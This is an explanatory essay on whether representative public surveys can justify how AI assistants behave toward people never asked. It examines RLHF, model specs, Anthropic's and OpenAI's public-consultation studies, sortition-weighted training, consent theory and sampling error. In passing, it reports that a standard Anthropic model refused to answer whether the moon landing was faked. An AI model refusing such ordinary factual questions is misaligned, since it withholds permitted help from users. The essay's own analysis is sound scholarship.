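# Can a Representative Survey Justify AI Behaviour Decisions for People Who Were Not Asked?

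## What is being claimed when a survey is used to decide how an AI behaves?

Companies that build AI assistants, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, decide in advance how those assistants will treat people the companies will never meet. These decisions range from small ones, like how long an answer should be, to serious ones, like what the assistant does when a user seems about to hurt themselves. Company staff make most of them. Both firms have also consulted the public, though according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) neither has fully incorporated the results into its models.

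A company that consults the public might ask a thousand people and then apply what it learns to everyone who uses the product, and to some people who don't. The natural defence is that the sample was representative, meaning that the company chose or weighted it to match a defined population on stated characteristics, such as age, sex and region. How good this defence is depends on whether the company is claiming to know what the public thinks, to know what a particular person it didn't ask would want, or to have the right to decide for that person. Statisticians can help only with the first claim. Bioethicists have spent decades on the other two, because hospitals treat unconscious patients and take organs from the dead.

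### How a company sets a default

After its first round of training, a language model can continue a text but has no settled way of dealing with a person. Developers commonly give it one through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment of the method, describes the usual steps. Developers first train the model further on good answers that people have written. They then show raters, people paid or recruited to judge outputs, two answers to the same request and ask which they prefer. From many of these comparisons, the developers build a reward model, a second model that scores any answer in line with the raters' preferences. Finally, they adjust the language model until it produces answers that score well. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly.

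A rater who prefers the politer of two answers slightly changes the manners of a product used in countries she has never visited, though nobody elected her. *Position* (2026), which opposes aligning AI to people's aggregate preferences, complains that in practice these are whichever preferences the annotation budget happened to sample. The complaint is polemical, but it explains why a company might want to hear from a group it had picked to resemble the public.

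Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, observes that developers rarely specify what role raters play, and describes three possibilities. Raters might extend the designers' own judgement about what the outputs should be. They might provide independent evidence about some moral or social fact. Or they might have authority of their own, as representatives of the broader population, to determine what the model does. Coyne recommends that developers split the raters' task into parts and decide which role fits each part. A public survey is ambiguous in the same way, since a company can treat the answers as evidence about what people want or count them as votes.

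Companies also write rules down and train their models towards them. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own a model spec. Both separate fixed rules, which no user can switch off, from defaults, which the model follows unless instructed otherwise. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a default as the assistant's "best guess" where the user or developer has stated no preference. For example, a fixed rule bars the model from helping a user make a bomb, but a user can override the default against abuse by asking the assistant to roast him.

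OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives the example of a request for computer code that doesn't say whether the user wants a detailed explanation or just code that runs. The assistant has to do one or the other, and deciding afresh each time would make its behaviour harder to predict, so a default is useful. A company cannot avoid having defaults outside coding either, because an assistant that does nothing when a user seems to be in danger is also following one.

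At OpenAI, any employee may comment on the spec or propose a change, dozens have written parts of it, and staff from several departments approve the final text. OpenAI also takes feedback from the public. The employees who write and approve the spec are few compared with the hundreds of millions of users OpenAI mentions in it, and OpenAI concedes there that the defaults "will not work for all users and contexts". In *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, Anthropic argues that because many people with different needs send Claude the same message, its way of answering is closer to a policy than to an individual choice. Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the message and look for the best response to all of them.

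Defaults also affect people who have never used the product. Anthropic distinguishes people whose instructions Claude should follow from people whose interests it should only take into account, such as the other side in a negotiation Claude conducts for someone. An unsampled person is therefore anyone who is affected by a decision but was not asked, whether or not they belong to the population the company surveyed.

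### An emergency contact and a tone of voice

In a hypothetical case, a company runs an assistant with 50 million users. It asks a representative sample of 1,000 people whether the assistant may alert a user's emergency contact when the user seems to be in danger. Of these, 800 say yes and 200 say no. The company makes alerting the default for everybody.

If the sample is accurate, about 40 million users would have said yes and about 10 million would object. Even if everyone in the sample was a user, the company has asked only one user in 50,000. Most objectors will never seem to be in danger, so the assistant will never act on the rule in their case, but they will still live under a rule they would have rejected. A much smaller number will find that the assistant has written to their brother, which gives them a different and more serious complaint. The brother was not surveyed either, and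 he may have views about receiving such a message.

People would understandably disagree about this. An alert might save a life, but it might also go to the very person the user is afraid of, or result from misreading a draft of a crime novel. Anthropic gives reasons for caution in a related case, where Claude sees signs that a business it is working for is committing fraud. Claude often sees only part of the situation, cannot always check what it has been told, and may repeat a mistake across many conversations. When there is a risk to life, Anthropic wants Claude to point the user to emergency services, whatever the business deploying it has instructed. But pointing the user to help is different from telling somebody else about the user, which is what the invented company's assistant does.

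OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a real feature similar to the invented example. It is optional and lets an adult user name another adult whom OpenAI may notify about a serious risk of self-harm. The feature turns on only if the contact accepts an invitation within a week. When automated systems detect a possible risk, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact, and trained staff review the case before any message is sent. The message gives a general reason but includes no transcript. Either person can withdraw at any time. OpenAI therefore relies on both people's prior agreement, whereas the company in the invented example has neither person's agreement and relies on the survey instead.

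Suppose the company also asks the same 1,000 people whether the assistant's tone should be formal, and 80% again say yes. As with the alert, some 10 million users would have preferred something else. But a user who finds the assistant stiff can ask it to be less formal and get a different reply within seconds. OpenAI also lists tone among the defaults that can change with context, without an explicit request. An alert can't be taken back once it is sent. If the company may impose the formal tone but not the alert, or needs a much better reason to impose the alert, the survey percentages can't explain the difference, because they are the same in both cases.

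### The argument in four steps

A company that goes from 800 yeses to a default for 50 million people is relying on an argument, whether or not anyone there has written it out. In full it looks like this:

1. The sample's answers match the population's.
2. The population's answers indicate what an unsampled person would want.
3. Knowing what someone would want permits acting on it without asking.
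4. Where people differ, the majority's answer may be applied to the rest.

Each step needs its own defence, and support for one does little for the others.

Step 1 is a claim about a total. To defend it, the company would describe how it found its 1,000 people, who declined to take part and how it worded the question. It would allow for an error of a few percentage points. It would also have to name the population, because the users of this assistant and the adults of one country are different groups.

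Step 2 moves from a claim about the population to a claim about one person. Suppose Ines is a user who was not surveyed. If the company knows only that she belongs to the population, four in five seems a fair estimate of the chance that she would say yes. A defender of step 2 has to explain why that estimate is good enough to count as knowing something about Ines, and why a survey answer given on a calm day is a guide to what she would want on a bad night.

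Step 3 infers a permission from a fact. Even if a man is quite sure that his neighbour would lend him her car, many people would still expect him to ask. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, makes the general point that we cannot work out what we ought to do just by studying what people do or believe. Defending Step 3 therefore requires a moral principle about when a good guess at a person's wishes can replace asking them, and better data about Ines cannot supply that principle.

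The company needs step 4 because of the 10 million users who would not want the alert. Even if step 3 is sound, it only justifies acting on what someone would want. The company can't identify these users without asking them, so it gives everyone the same answer and has to explain why that should be the larger group's answer. It might appeal to fairness, to how much each side stands to lose, or to the way legislative majorities routinely outvote minorities. If it relies on the comparison with legislatures, it must also show that a survey resembles a vote in the respects that matter.

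One step can hold when another fails. A company could have a flawless sample but no right to act on it. Sending alerts could also be right even with a worthless sample, if alerts save enough lives, because that justification doesn't depend on what 800 people said. Some defenders will want to go straight from step 1 to step 4, counting the survey as a vote and making no claim about what Ines in particular would want. This is Coyne's authority model with survey respondents in place of raters, and it depends entirely on the company's right to treat 1,000 people as an electorate.

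### Consent and legitimacy

Step 3 does without the consent that people normally expect to be asked for before others interfere with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes consent as one person agreeing to another person's doing something to her, under a certain description of what that is. A user who has ticked a box for "safety features" has therefore not obviously agreed to a message telling her brother that she sounds desperate. In medicine, consent also has to be informed and voluntary, and the patient has to be capable of deciding. Without such consent, a substantial intervention on a capable adult is generally impermissible, even if her doctors recommend it and it would do her good.

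Actual consent is agreement a person has given. She may give it expressly, with a signature, or tacitly, as when a patient sees the nurse coming with a syringe and doesn't protest, since by convention her silence counts as a yes. Presumed consent means treating a person as having agreed, without asking, because she is thought likely to agree or has not objected. Doctors rely on it when they treat an unconscious stranger, and some governments rely on it when they let surgeons take organs from anyone who died without opting out. Hypothetical consent is the agreement a person would have given if asked under stated conditions, for instance while awake and aware of the facts.

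The two ideas are easy to confuse. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, "presumed consent" can mean that the patient has presumably agreed already, which critics call a fiction, or that she presumably would have agreed. One possible reason to believe she would have agreed is that most people would and nothing suggests she is different. Steps 2 and 3 rely on the same reasoning. The company with the emergency alert does not have Ines's agreement, but it has the agreement of 800 other people and no sign that she differs from them.

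Legitimacy is the right to make a decision for others, which is different from the decision being correct or popular. Philosophers developed the idea for states. John Locke held that nobody comes under another's political power without their own consent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010). John Rawls accepted that an institution can be legitimate and still unjust. *Position* notes that majorities have often endorsed discriminatory rules, so a fair procedure does not guarantee a good result. An AI company is not a state, and its users can leave, but Gabriel still asks who has the right to decide for AI, as Locke did for kings, and considers several procedures that might be fair. People might converge on shared principles for different reasons. They might consider what they would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or place in society.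 Or their individual views might be added up, and a survey followed by majority rule is a simple way to do that.

On a rival definition, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, an authority is legitimate when the people under it believe it is. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) adopts a version of this, treating legitimacy as an audience's recognition that power is exercised rightfully. A survey could measure legitimacy in this sense directly if it asked the right question. The invented company asked whether its assistant may send an alert, not whether the company may settle the matter for 50 million people by polling 1,000. A respondent could easily approve of the alert but object to the company settling the matter that way.

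## How have AI developers used samples of the public?

The company with the emergency alert set its default directly from 800 yes answers. Anthropic and OpenAI have taken more steps when consulting the public. Their researchers chose the questions, reworded or interpreted the answers and, in OpenAI's case, rejected some of them. Readers need to know who made each of those choices, as well as who was in the sample, to judge what these exercises can support.

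### A constitution made from votes

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers at Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried in 2023 to train a model on rules that ordinary Americans had proposed and voted for. Through a survey company, they recruited 1,002 people to match the US adult population on age, gender, income and geography. They couldn't match on race because they depended on the survey company's demographic tools. They also excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI, because a trial run without that filter had produced poor data. The sample therefore represented Americans who already knew something about generative AI.

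Participants used a version of Polis, an online tool on which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, seven of them inspired by the constitution Anthropic was then using for Claude. Each participant had to vote on 30 statements before adding one. In total, participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

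The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They removed one proposal, that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no means of reporting anything, so changing its constitution would have achieved nothing. They might well have removed a proposal to alert a user's emergency contact for the same reason.

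To choose among the remaining statements, the researchers used the voting records to sort participants into two opinion groups. They estimated the share of each group that would agree with a statement and multiplied the two shares:

score = (share of group A agreeing) × (share of group B agreeing)

A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other scores 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8). If hardly anyone in the smaller group agrees with a statement, its score will be close to zero even if everyone in the larger group agrees.

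The lowest score among the statements included in the constitution was about 0.723, so even the statement with 90% and 80% support would have just missed. If 80% of each group had favoured the emergency alert, it would have scored 0.64, which was the average for all the statements but well below the score needed for inclusion.

The researchers set the threshold to match the length of Anthropic's existing constitution, not according to how much agreement they thought a rule needs. They counted 95 distinct ideas in that constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas. They wanted the two documents to be of similar length so that the training would work and the comparison would be fair. If Anthropic's constitution had been half as long, a rule would have needed stronger public agreement to be included.

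Next the researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "choose the most respectful response". They used the resulting 75 principles in a method called Constitutional AI. In this method, a model compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the one that better fits a written principle. Developers then train on those choices in place of some human ratings. The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same.

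About half the concepts appeared in both constitutions. The public constitution put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people, and more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid. The two models scored almost identically on a broad test of language understanding (72.3% for the public model, 72.4% for the standard one) and on school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public model showed less bias on all nine dimensions, including age, disability and religion, of a test that checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question gives too little information to answer. People who chatted with both models rated them about equally helpful and rated the standard model slightly more harmless, a difference that was only just statistically significant.

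When Huang and colleagues compared the models' answers with US opinion polls, the public model resembled Americans less than the standard model did, by two or three percentage points for every political group. They think this is because the public model's principles about impartiality led it to decline more often to give an opinion. This is plausible, since people with firm political views may still want an assistant that keeps out of politics, and a model that follows their wishes will then sound less like them. The public model was more willing to answer questions of evidence. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why scientists think it was real, while the standard model refused to answer.

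These comparisons are indirect, because the researchers had no way to measure how closely either model followed its constitution. They also didn't ask participants what should happen when two principles conflict. Agreement was high, and on a typical statement the "agree" and "disagree" shares were 75 percentage points apart. But participants voted on general statements without seeing examples of the model's behaviour. Few people will vote against a value as general as respect, and Huang and colleagues accept that people who share a principle may disagree about how to apply it.

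### Ranking answers instead of proposing rules

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes a study that asked roughly 1,000 people in 19 countries about particular AI answers. About a third of them lived in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain themselves in their own language. They varied widely in age, education and use of AI, but OpenAI doesn't claim that their make-up matched any defined population, so this wasn't a representative sample in the strict sense.

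OpenAI's researchers chose artificial user requests where reasonable people might disagree about the best reply. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 requests, each with four possible answers that the researchers had generated to reflect different opinions about how to respond. Participants ranked the four answers, gave their reasons, and rated a list of criteria for a good answer, to which they could add their own.

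OpenAI did not ask participants to read the Model Spec. To find out whether they agreed with it, OpenAI gave the spec to GPT-5 Thinking, one of its reasoning models, and told it to rank the same answers according to the spec. On average, participants agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lowest on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

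Unlike the 80% who approved the emergency alert, this 80% is how often people's rankings matched one model's interpretation of the spec. A person could agree with most of those rankings and still object strongly to a particular rule. OpenAI also admits that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the spec, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the spec itself. Another model might have interpreted the same rules differently.

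OpenAI then tried two ways of turning disagreements about single answers into proposals for general rules. In the first, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the spec, and kept those that brought the ranker closer to the participants. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, inferring from one conversation, for example, that participants would want the assistant to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. But it would not be practical for a researcher to read every response with far more participants.

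OpenAI staff reviewed the proposals, weighing them against safety policy, planned product changes and risks that the study couldn't reveal. OpenAI had already decided that proposals about rules higher in the spec's hierarchy would be less likely to succeed. It also distinguished changes to the principles themselves from clarifications, which make the wording match what a principle already meant.

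OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the study, gives the wording of one change that OpenAI adopted. The old text allowed "general persuasive political content" as long as it didn't exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new text kept that condition and allowed political content written for a broad or unspecified audience, whichever politician, party or campaign it concerned. The change made an existing permission clearer, and it is hard to see as a large concession to the participants.

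OpenAI did not adopt two bigger changes that participants requested. Many wanted the assistant to write political content tailored to particular audiences, which OpenAI refused because of the risk of individually targeted persuasion on a huge scale. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI said fitted its earlier intentions but needed more research and product work first. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news report, describes the same two refusals and notes that the company kept the final decision. The October 2025 edition of the spec still barred erotica, but OpenAI said it was exploring ways to allow it in age-appropriate settings. OpenAI said the demand came from users and developers who had asked for a "grown-up mode" after the first edition came out in May 2024.

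Both reasons for refusing may be good, but nobody had put them to the participants, who judged each answer in isolation. For example, OpenAI says they considered erotica without considering children's safety. Some might have changed their minds after hearing the company's concerns, and others might have thought the concerns exaggerated. The study can't show how many would have done either, because it recorded only their first reactions, which the company then overruled.

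They had no say over the successful proposals either. OpenAI acknowledges that it never checked the final proposals with the people whose answers had inspired them, and that it could only be sure it had understood those people by asking them. It also lists as limits the small size of the sample relative to the world's population, the English requirement, and the influence of its own choice of prompts. It worries that a process with many automated parts may lack legitimacy because people will find it hard to follow. OpenAI looked for preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later work.

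### The reasons behind the rankings

Some of that disagreement became visible in January 2026, when OpenAI released the criteria that participants had rated and written. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) contains about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. Participants rated each criterion from −10 (the assistant should firmly avoid this) to +10 (the assistant should certainly do this). The criteria that participants wrote themselves are less well tested, because each was rated only by the person who wrote it.

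The dataset comes in two versions. The full version keeps criteria that contradict each other, while the core version keeps at most four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt. In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. Participants on average favoured stating a clear moral objection, but they also favoured a neutral tone that doesn't scold the user. The core version omits both criteria and has the assistant warn about the legal risks, challenge the stereotype, point out the advantages of having women in leadership and avoid encouraging men-only job adverts. A developer who trained on the core version would get usable instructions but no indication that participants had favoured conflicting criteria about tone. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core version often reflects the dominant views in the pool.

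They also tested whether the criteria could predict how people would rank new answers. For the full version, they scored an answer by adding up the weights of the criteria it met. A criterion's weight was its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who had rated it, so a criterion with sixteen raters had twice the weight of one with a single rater and the same average. For the core version, they counted the criteria an answer met.

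The test used 140 of the prompts and 982 people, 685 from the original study and 297 new. When two answers had different scores, individual participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs. Part of the difference is unavoidable, because no single score can agree with two people who disagree with each other. Still, in this test the method followed the group's overall preference fairly well and was much less reliable about any one member.

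OpenAI published the criteria and presents them as the participants' views, not its own. It suggests using the scores to see where a model's behaviour differs from what a group of people wanted. It says a high score isn't always desirable, because the group's preferences can conflict with safety or intellectual freedom.

### Anthropic's constitution and its survey

In the 2023 experiment, 1,002 Americans said which rules they would support, but Anthropic wrote its January 2026 constitution itself. Anthropic now asks Claude to imagine 1,000 users. This may remind Claude how varied its real users are, but imagined users can't propose rules or vote them down.

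In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published the first results of the Anthropic Public Record, a survey of 51,993 people aged 16 and over in the United States, including Puerto Rico. The polling firm YouGov ran it online in November and December 2025, with responses weighted to match census figures on state, age, gender, education, and race or ethnicity. The sample was about fifty times the size of either of the other two, and Anthropic puts the national margin of sampling error at 0.6 percentage points. It also included people who never use AI, unlike a separate study in which Anthropic interviewed 81,000 Claude users around the world.

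The survey measured attitudes to AI. Respondents chose their three greatest hopes for AI from a list of 17, and 48% chose curing diseases. Job losses worried the most people (64%) out of 20 possible harms. Most respondents (71%) wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI. AI companies were trusted by 15% to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey, while 43% trusted independent experts.

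None of the published results concerns what Claude should do in a particular situation, and applying them to one would take a good deal of interpretation. The second most common fear, at 56%, was that people would come to depend on AI to think for them. Suppose a student asks Claude to write an essay. The fear might be a reason for Claude to offer help with an outline first, to write the essay and explain it, or to assume that the student knows what she needs. The survey results don't show which of these is best, so someone at Anthropic would have to decide. Anthropic plans to repeat the survey regularly and eventually extend it beyond the United States, so it may show how attitudes change.

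### Choosing raters by lottery

Researchers at Cornell University have tried to make ordinary training more representative without a separate consultation. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, address the problem that the raters whose preferences train a model are usually people who were easy to recruit. Their method is based on sortition, the selection of people by lottery, which some governments use to fill citizens' assemblies.

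They used PRISM, an existing dataset in which 1,394 people had rated models' answers and given details about themselves. From these raters they drew a panel of 145 to match US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The quotas applied to one characteristic at a time, so a panel could have the right number of women and of people over 65 without having the right number of women over 65.

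Many different panels can satisfy the same quotas, so a computer program set the odds of the lottery. It first maximised the chance of the person least likely to be picked, then that of the next least likely, and so on. People with the same seven characteristics always had the same chance.

Sana and colleagues trained models in two ways. The "hard panel" model learned only from the 145 people drawn. The "soft panel" model learned from everybody, but each rater's influence was proportional to their chance of being drawn. If one rater had a 30% chance and another a 10% chance, the first counted three times as much. The reason for these weights is that they reproduce the average over all the panels the lottery might have drawn:

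average panel objective = (1/k) × Σ πᵢLᵢ

Here k is the number of seats, πᵢ is rater i's chance of getting one, and Lᵢ measures how badly the model fits that rater's preferences. The model is trained to make the total small. Making hundreds of comparisons gave a rater no more weight than making a few, because Lᵢ is an average over each person's comparisons.

The researchers tested the trained models against the 75 principles that the American public had produced in 2023. A language model, GPT-5.2, wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers by how well they fitted the principle. For the largest model they trained, with eight billion parameters, the hard-panel version beat a version trained on the full, unweighted dataset in 61.8% of comparisons. The soft-panel version beat it in 52.0%, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points, where 50% would mean that the two versions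 did equally well.

The gap between those two figures makes the result hard to interpret. If the hard panel did better because it resembled the US population, the soft version should have shared much of the benefit, since its weights stand for the average of such panels. The hard panel supplied only about a tenth as many comparisons as the full pool, so its model went over each one about twenty times to keep the amount of training equal. This repetition may have helped, but when Sana and colleagues retrained the model for fewer steps, the order of the models stayed the same, with slightly smaller gaps. They drew only one panel, so its advantage could also have been luck. Even the soft version's small gain may not come entirely from demographics, because the version it beat gave more influence to people who had made more comparisons.

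The panel matched American adults on all seven characteristics within the allowed tolerance, but only 56 of its 145 members took part from the United States. Another 27 were in the United Kingdom, and the rest were elsewhere. Sana and colleagues explain that they accepted raters from other countries to have enough people to choose from, and they caution that quotas are imperfect proxies for values.

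### Advice, evidence or decision

In the 2023 experiment, the researchers set the procedure and then let participants' votes select the principles. The sample's influence is easiest to see in the principles that Anthropic's own constitution lacked. This came close to letting participants decide, but their votes affected only an experimental model's constitution, and the researchers controlled the moderation, the threshold for inclusion and the final wording. Huang and colleagues avoid claiming that the result expressed the will of the American public.

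OpenAI treated its participants as advisers. It adopted some of their views and set others aside, and its staff made the final decision on every change. In March 2026 OpenAI listed public feedback among its reasons for revising the spec, along with problems found in testing, new safety policies and new products. Outside researchers can use the released criteria as evidence of what a particular group of people wanted and why, whether or not OpenAI follows them.

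The Cornell raters had the most direct influence on a model, because researchers trained it on their preferences without a committee in between. But they had given their ratings for an earlier dataset and had not been asked to act for the American public. The amount of influence researchers gave these groups does not establish whether any of them had the authority to decide for other people.

Anthropic uses the Public Record as evidence about hopes and fears. It says measuring these more clearly will help companies address them, but it hasn't committed to changing Claude's behaviour in response to any particular answer.

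## What does a representative sample show about people who were not asked?

Step 1 of the argument for the emergency alert is that the answers of 1,000 people match those of 50 million. A sample that small can be enough if the company selects the 1,000 people properly and they respond.

### Why chance works

Suppose the company gives every user a number and has a computer draw 1,000 numbers at random. A user who would object to the alert is then as likely to be drawn as one who would welcome it, and the company doesn't need to know why anyone objects. Zhao (2020), in *Sample representation in the social sciences*, calls random selection "maximally uninformative", because nothing about a person can influence whether she is selected. The encyclopedia article *Sample Surveys* compares random selection to mixing a container of apples before taking some out.

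In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman showed how to calculate a range from a random sample so that, in a chosen proportion of samples (usually 95%), the range contains the population's true figure, whatever the population is like. As Zhao explains, this guarantee applies to the method, not to any one sample. Ten flips of a fair coin give exactly five heads only about a quarter of the time, and a random draw of users can likewise include too many cautious people. The company can say that its method usually gives a figure close to the true one, but it can't promise that this sample did.

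In a quota sample, the company decides how many women, under-30s and Texans it wants and recruits until it has them. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, repeat a textbook example of the reasoning behind such matching. To estimate the average length of people's right arms, a researcher who already knows the lengths of their left arms could pick people whose left arms are close to average. This works because left and right arms are nearly the same length. Age, sex and region are probably much less closely related to whether somebody wants an assistant to contact her brother, and quotas don't account for whether she is afraid of him.

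Researchers use weighting to correct a sample's imbalances after collecting the answers. Suppose under-30s make up 40% of the company's users but only 20% of its sample, and 60% of the younger respondents want the alert, compared with 85% of the older ones. The raw result is 80%. If the company counts each younger respondent twice and each older one as three-quarters, the result drops to 75%. This correction is sound if the young people who answered resemble those who didn't, which the company can't tell from the weights.

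Researchers also have to choose which characteristics to weight by. Zhao compares three national surveys of mental health. The American one adjusted for seven characteristics, including race and education, the German one for four, and the Australian one for none, with little explanation of the choices. Zhao nevertheless thinks social scientists should judge a sample by how well it is balanced on the relevant features, since they can hardly ever draw a random one. That is reasonable, but it depends on someone choosing the right features. Anyone who treats the votes in Anthropic's 2023 experiment as representative of the country has to assume that age, gender, income and geography, among people who already knew about generative AI, capture most of what divides Americans about chatbots.

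### Several meanings of one word

Statisticians don't agree on what "representative" means. William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller reviewed the literature in the late 1970s and found nine definitions of a representative sample, all in common use according to *Statistics and language*. Some of them barely overlap. The word can mean that a sample is a miniature of the population, that it includes at least one of everything, or that no selective force shaped it. It can also mean a typical case, or serve only as general praise for the data. Neyman preferred to apply the word to methods rather than to samples. In his sense, a representative method can deliberately make one small group five times too large in the sample, as long as the researcher knows each person's chance of selection and corrects for it.

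Chasalow and Levy show how badly the "typical case" meaning of "representative" can go wrong. In 1929 Robert and Helen Lynd published *Middletown*, a bestselling study of Muncie, Indiana. They chose the town partly to be as representative as possible of American life, but they also wanted one with few Black or foreign-born residents, and they left Black residents' answers out of their results. Newspapers still treated the book as a portrait of the nation.

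The political theorist Hanna Pitkin, in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), connected representativeness with standing for other people by being sufficiently like them. Other accounts of political representation focus more on whether people authorised their representative and can hold her to account. In this second sense, a member of parliament may represent her voters even if she is richer and older than nearly all of them, and a group that matches the electorate perfectly may have no authorisation from anybody. George Gallup conflated resemblance with authorisation when he promoted his opinion polls to Americans in the 1930s and 1940s as "sampling referenda" and the voice of the common man. Chasalow and Levy point out that the polls also served businesses, newspapers and parties, and that Gallup's early samples used quotas that interviewers filled as they saw fit.

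Their history of American crop statistics shows the drawbacks of each method. From the 1860s, the US Department of Agriculture relied on volunteers, valued for their good judgement, to estimate the harvest for their whole neighbourhood. They were useful because they were unlike other farmers. When the estimates proved unreliable, officials asked farmers to report only on their own land, and eventually turned to probability sampling. Unlike the randomly chosen farmers, the old reporters had a lasting relationship with the department. An AI company that replaces a standing panel of thoughtful users with a random sample would make the same trade-off.

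For step 1, only statistical representation matters, which means the sample's answers match those the whole population would give, within a known error.

### The margin of error

For a simple random sample, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the share giving a certain answer and n is the number of people who answered. With 800 yeses out of 1,000, p is 0.8, so p(1 − p) is 0.16. Dividing by 1,000 and taking the square root gives about 0.0126, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. The company can reasonably put support for the alert between 77.5% and 82.5%.

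The formula for the margin of error doesn't include the size of the population, so a random sample of a thousand people describes 50 million users about as well as it describes 500,000. To halve the margin, the company would have to ask 4,000 people.

Estimates for small groups are much less precise. A group that makes up 1% of users, or half a million people, will supply about 10 of the 1,000 respondents. If those 10 are evenly split, the formula gives a margin of 31 points, so the group's true level of support could be anywhere from 19% to 81%. The formula is only a rough guide with so few respondents.

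A random sample of 1,000 users may include nobody from a group that makes up one in a thousand users. Each draw misses the group with probability 0.999, so all 1,000 miss it with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If the group is 50,000 users who are hiding from the relative their phone lists as an emergency contact, more than a third of such surveys would include none of them. The 80% figure could still be almost exactly right, because their answers would change it by at most 0.1 percentage points. A company can therefore estimate the total accurately and know nothing about the people the alert would endanger most.

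A larger sample reduces the margin of error. In a sample the size of Anthropic's Public Record, a group that makes up one in a thousand people would supply about 52 respondents, and the margin for an even split would fall to roughly 14 points. A company that already knows which group it is worried about can do better by recruiting extra members of that group, as Neyman's theory allows.

### Errors outside the formula

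The formula covers only the error that arises by chance in drawing the sample. In 1936 the magazine *Literary Digest* sent a survey about the coming presidential election to more than 10 million Americans, and 2.4 million replied. For a sample that large, the formula would give a margin of less than a tenth of a percentage point. The magazine predicted 43% for Franklin Roosevelt, who got 62%. Textbooks usually blame mailing lists that favoured the wealthy, but Zhao notes that this is disputed and that the main cause may have been that three-quarters of the people surveyed never answered. Statisticians call such failures nonsampling errors. In the encyclopedia entry *Errors*, Mosteller reports the complaint that statisticians neglect them even though they are often more important than sampling error.

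Many online surveys use opt-in panels, whose members sign up through adverts or websites that offer rewards. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* describes a 2021 test of six samples of about 5,000 American adults each. Three came from panels that had recruited people by drawing home addresses at random, and three from opt-in sources that used quotas for age, gender, race and education. Pew weighted all six the same way and compared them with 28 facts from official sources, such as how many people smoke or voted. The random panels were wrong by 2.6 points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. For a sample of 5,000, the formula gives a margin of error of at most 1.4 points.

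The opt-in samples were worst for adults under 30 and Hispanic adults, with average errors of about 11 points for each. Much of the error seemed to come from people who clicked "yes" to nearly everything. On average, 8% of opt-in respondents, and 15% of those under 30, said yes to at least 10 of 16 unrelated questions, compared with 1% or 2% on the random panels. The alert survey could have the same problem because it asks a yes-or-no question. If 80 of its 1,000 respondents would have said yes to anything, support among the other 920 is about 78%. The difference is small here, but a proposal that nobody wanted would appear to have 8% support.

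Random panels can also be unrepresentative. All three overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, probably because voters are more likely to agree to join panels. The opt-in samples were more accurate on this one measure. A company using a random panel might likewise over-represent public-spirited people, who may be more likely to approve of an assistant that intervenes for somebody's own good.

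Respondents can also use chatbots to answer surveys. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 paid survey-takers with 712,930 tasks they had completed on Prolific. The survey-takers had used ChatGPT for only 1% of the tasks, and 5% of the survey-takers accounted for nearly two-thirds of those cases. Just over half of the affected tasks involved a personal response, such as an attitude or preference. At that rate, ChatGPT use can't shift a figure of 80% by more than about one percentage point, so who joins the panel should concern a company more.

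Even a perfectly representative panel's answers depend on how the question is worded. More people would probably say yes to "May the assistant alert someone you trust if you seem to be in danger?" than to "May the company scan your private conversations and write to your family?", although both could describe the same feature. The results also depend on which examples people are shown. OpenAI found about 80% agreement with its rules using prompts that its researchers had picked to divide people. Agreement would presumably have been higher on uncontroversial requests, such as those for recipes, but neither figure would measure how much the public agrees with the rules in general.

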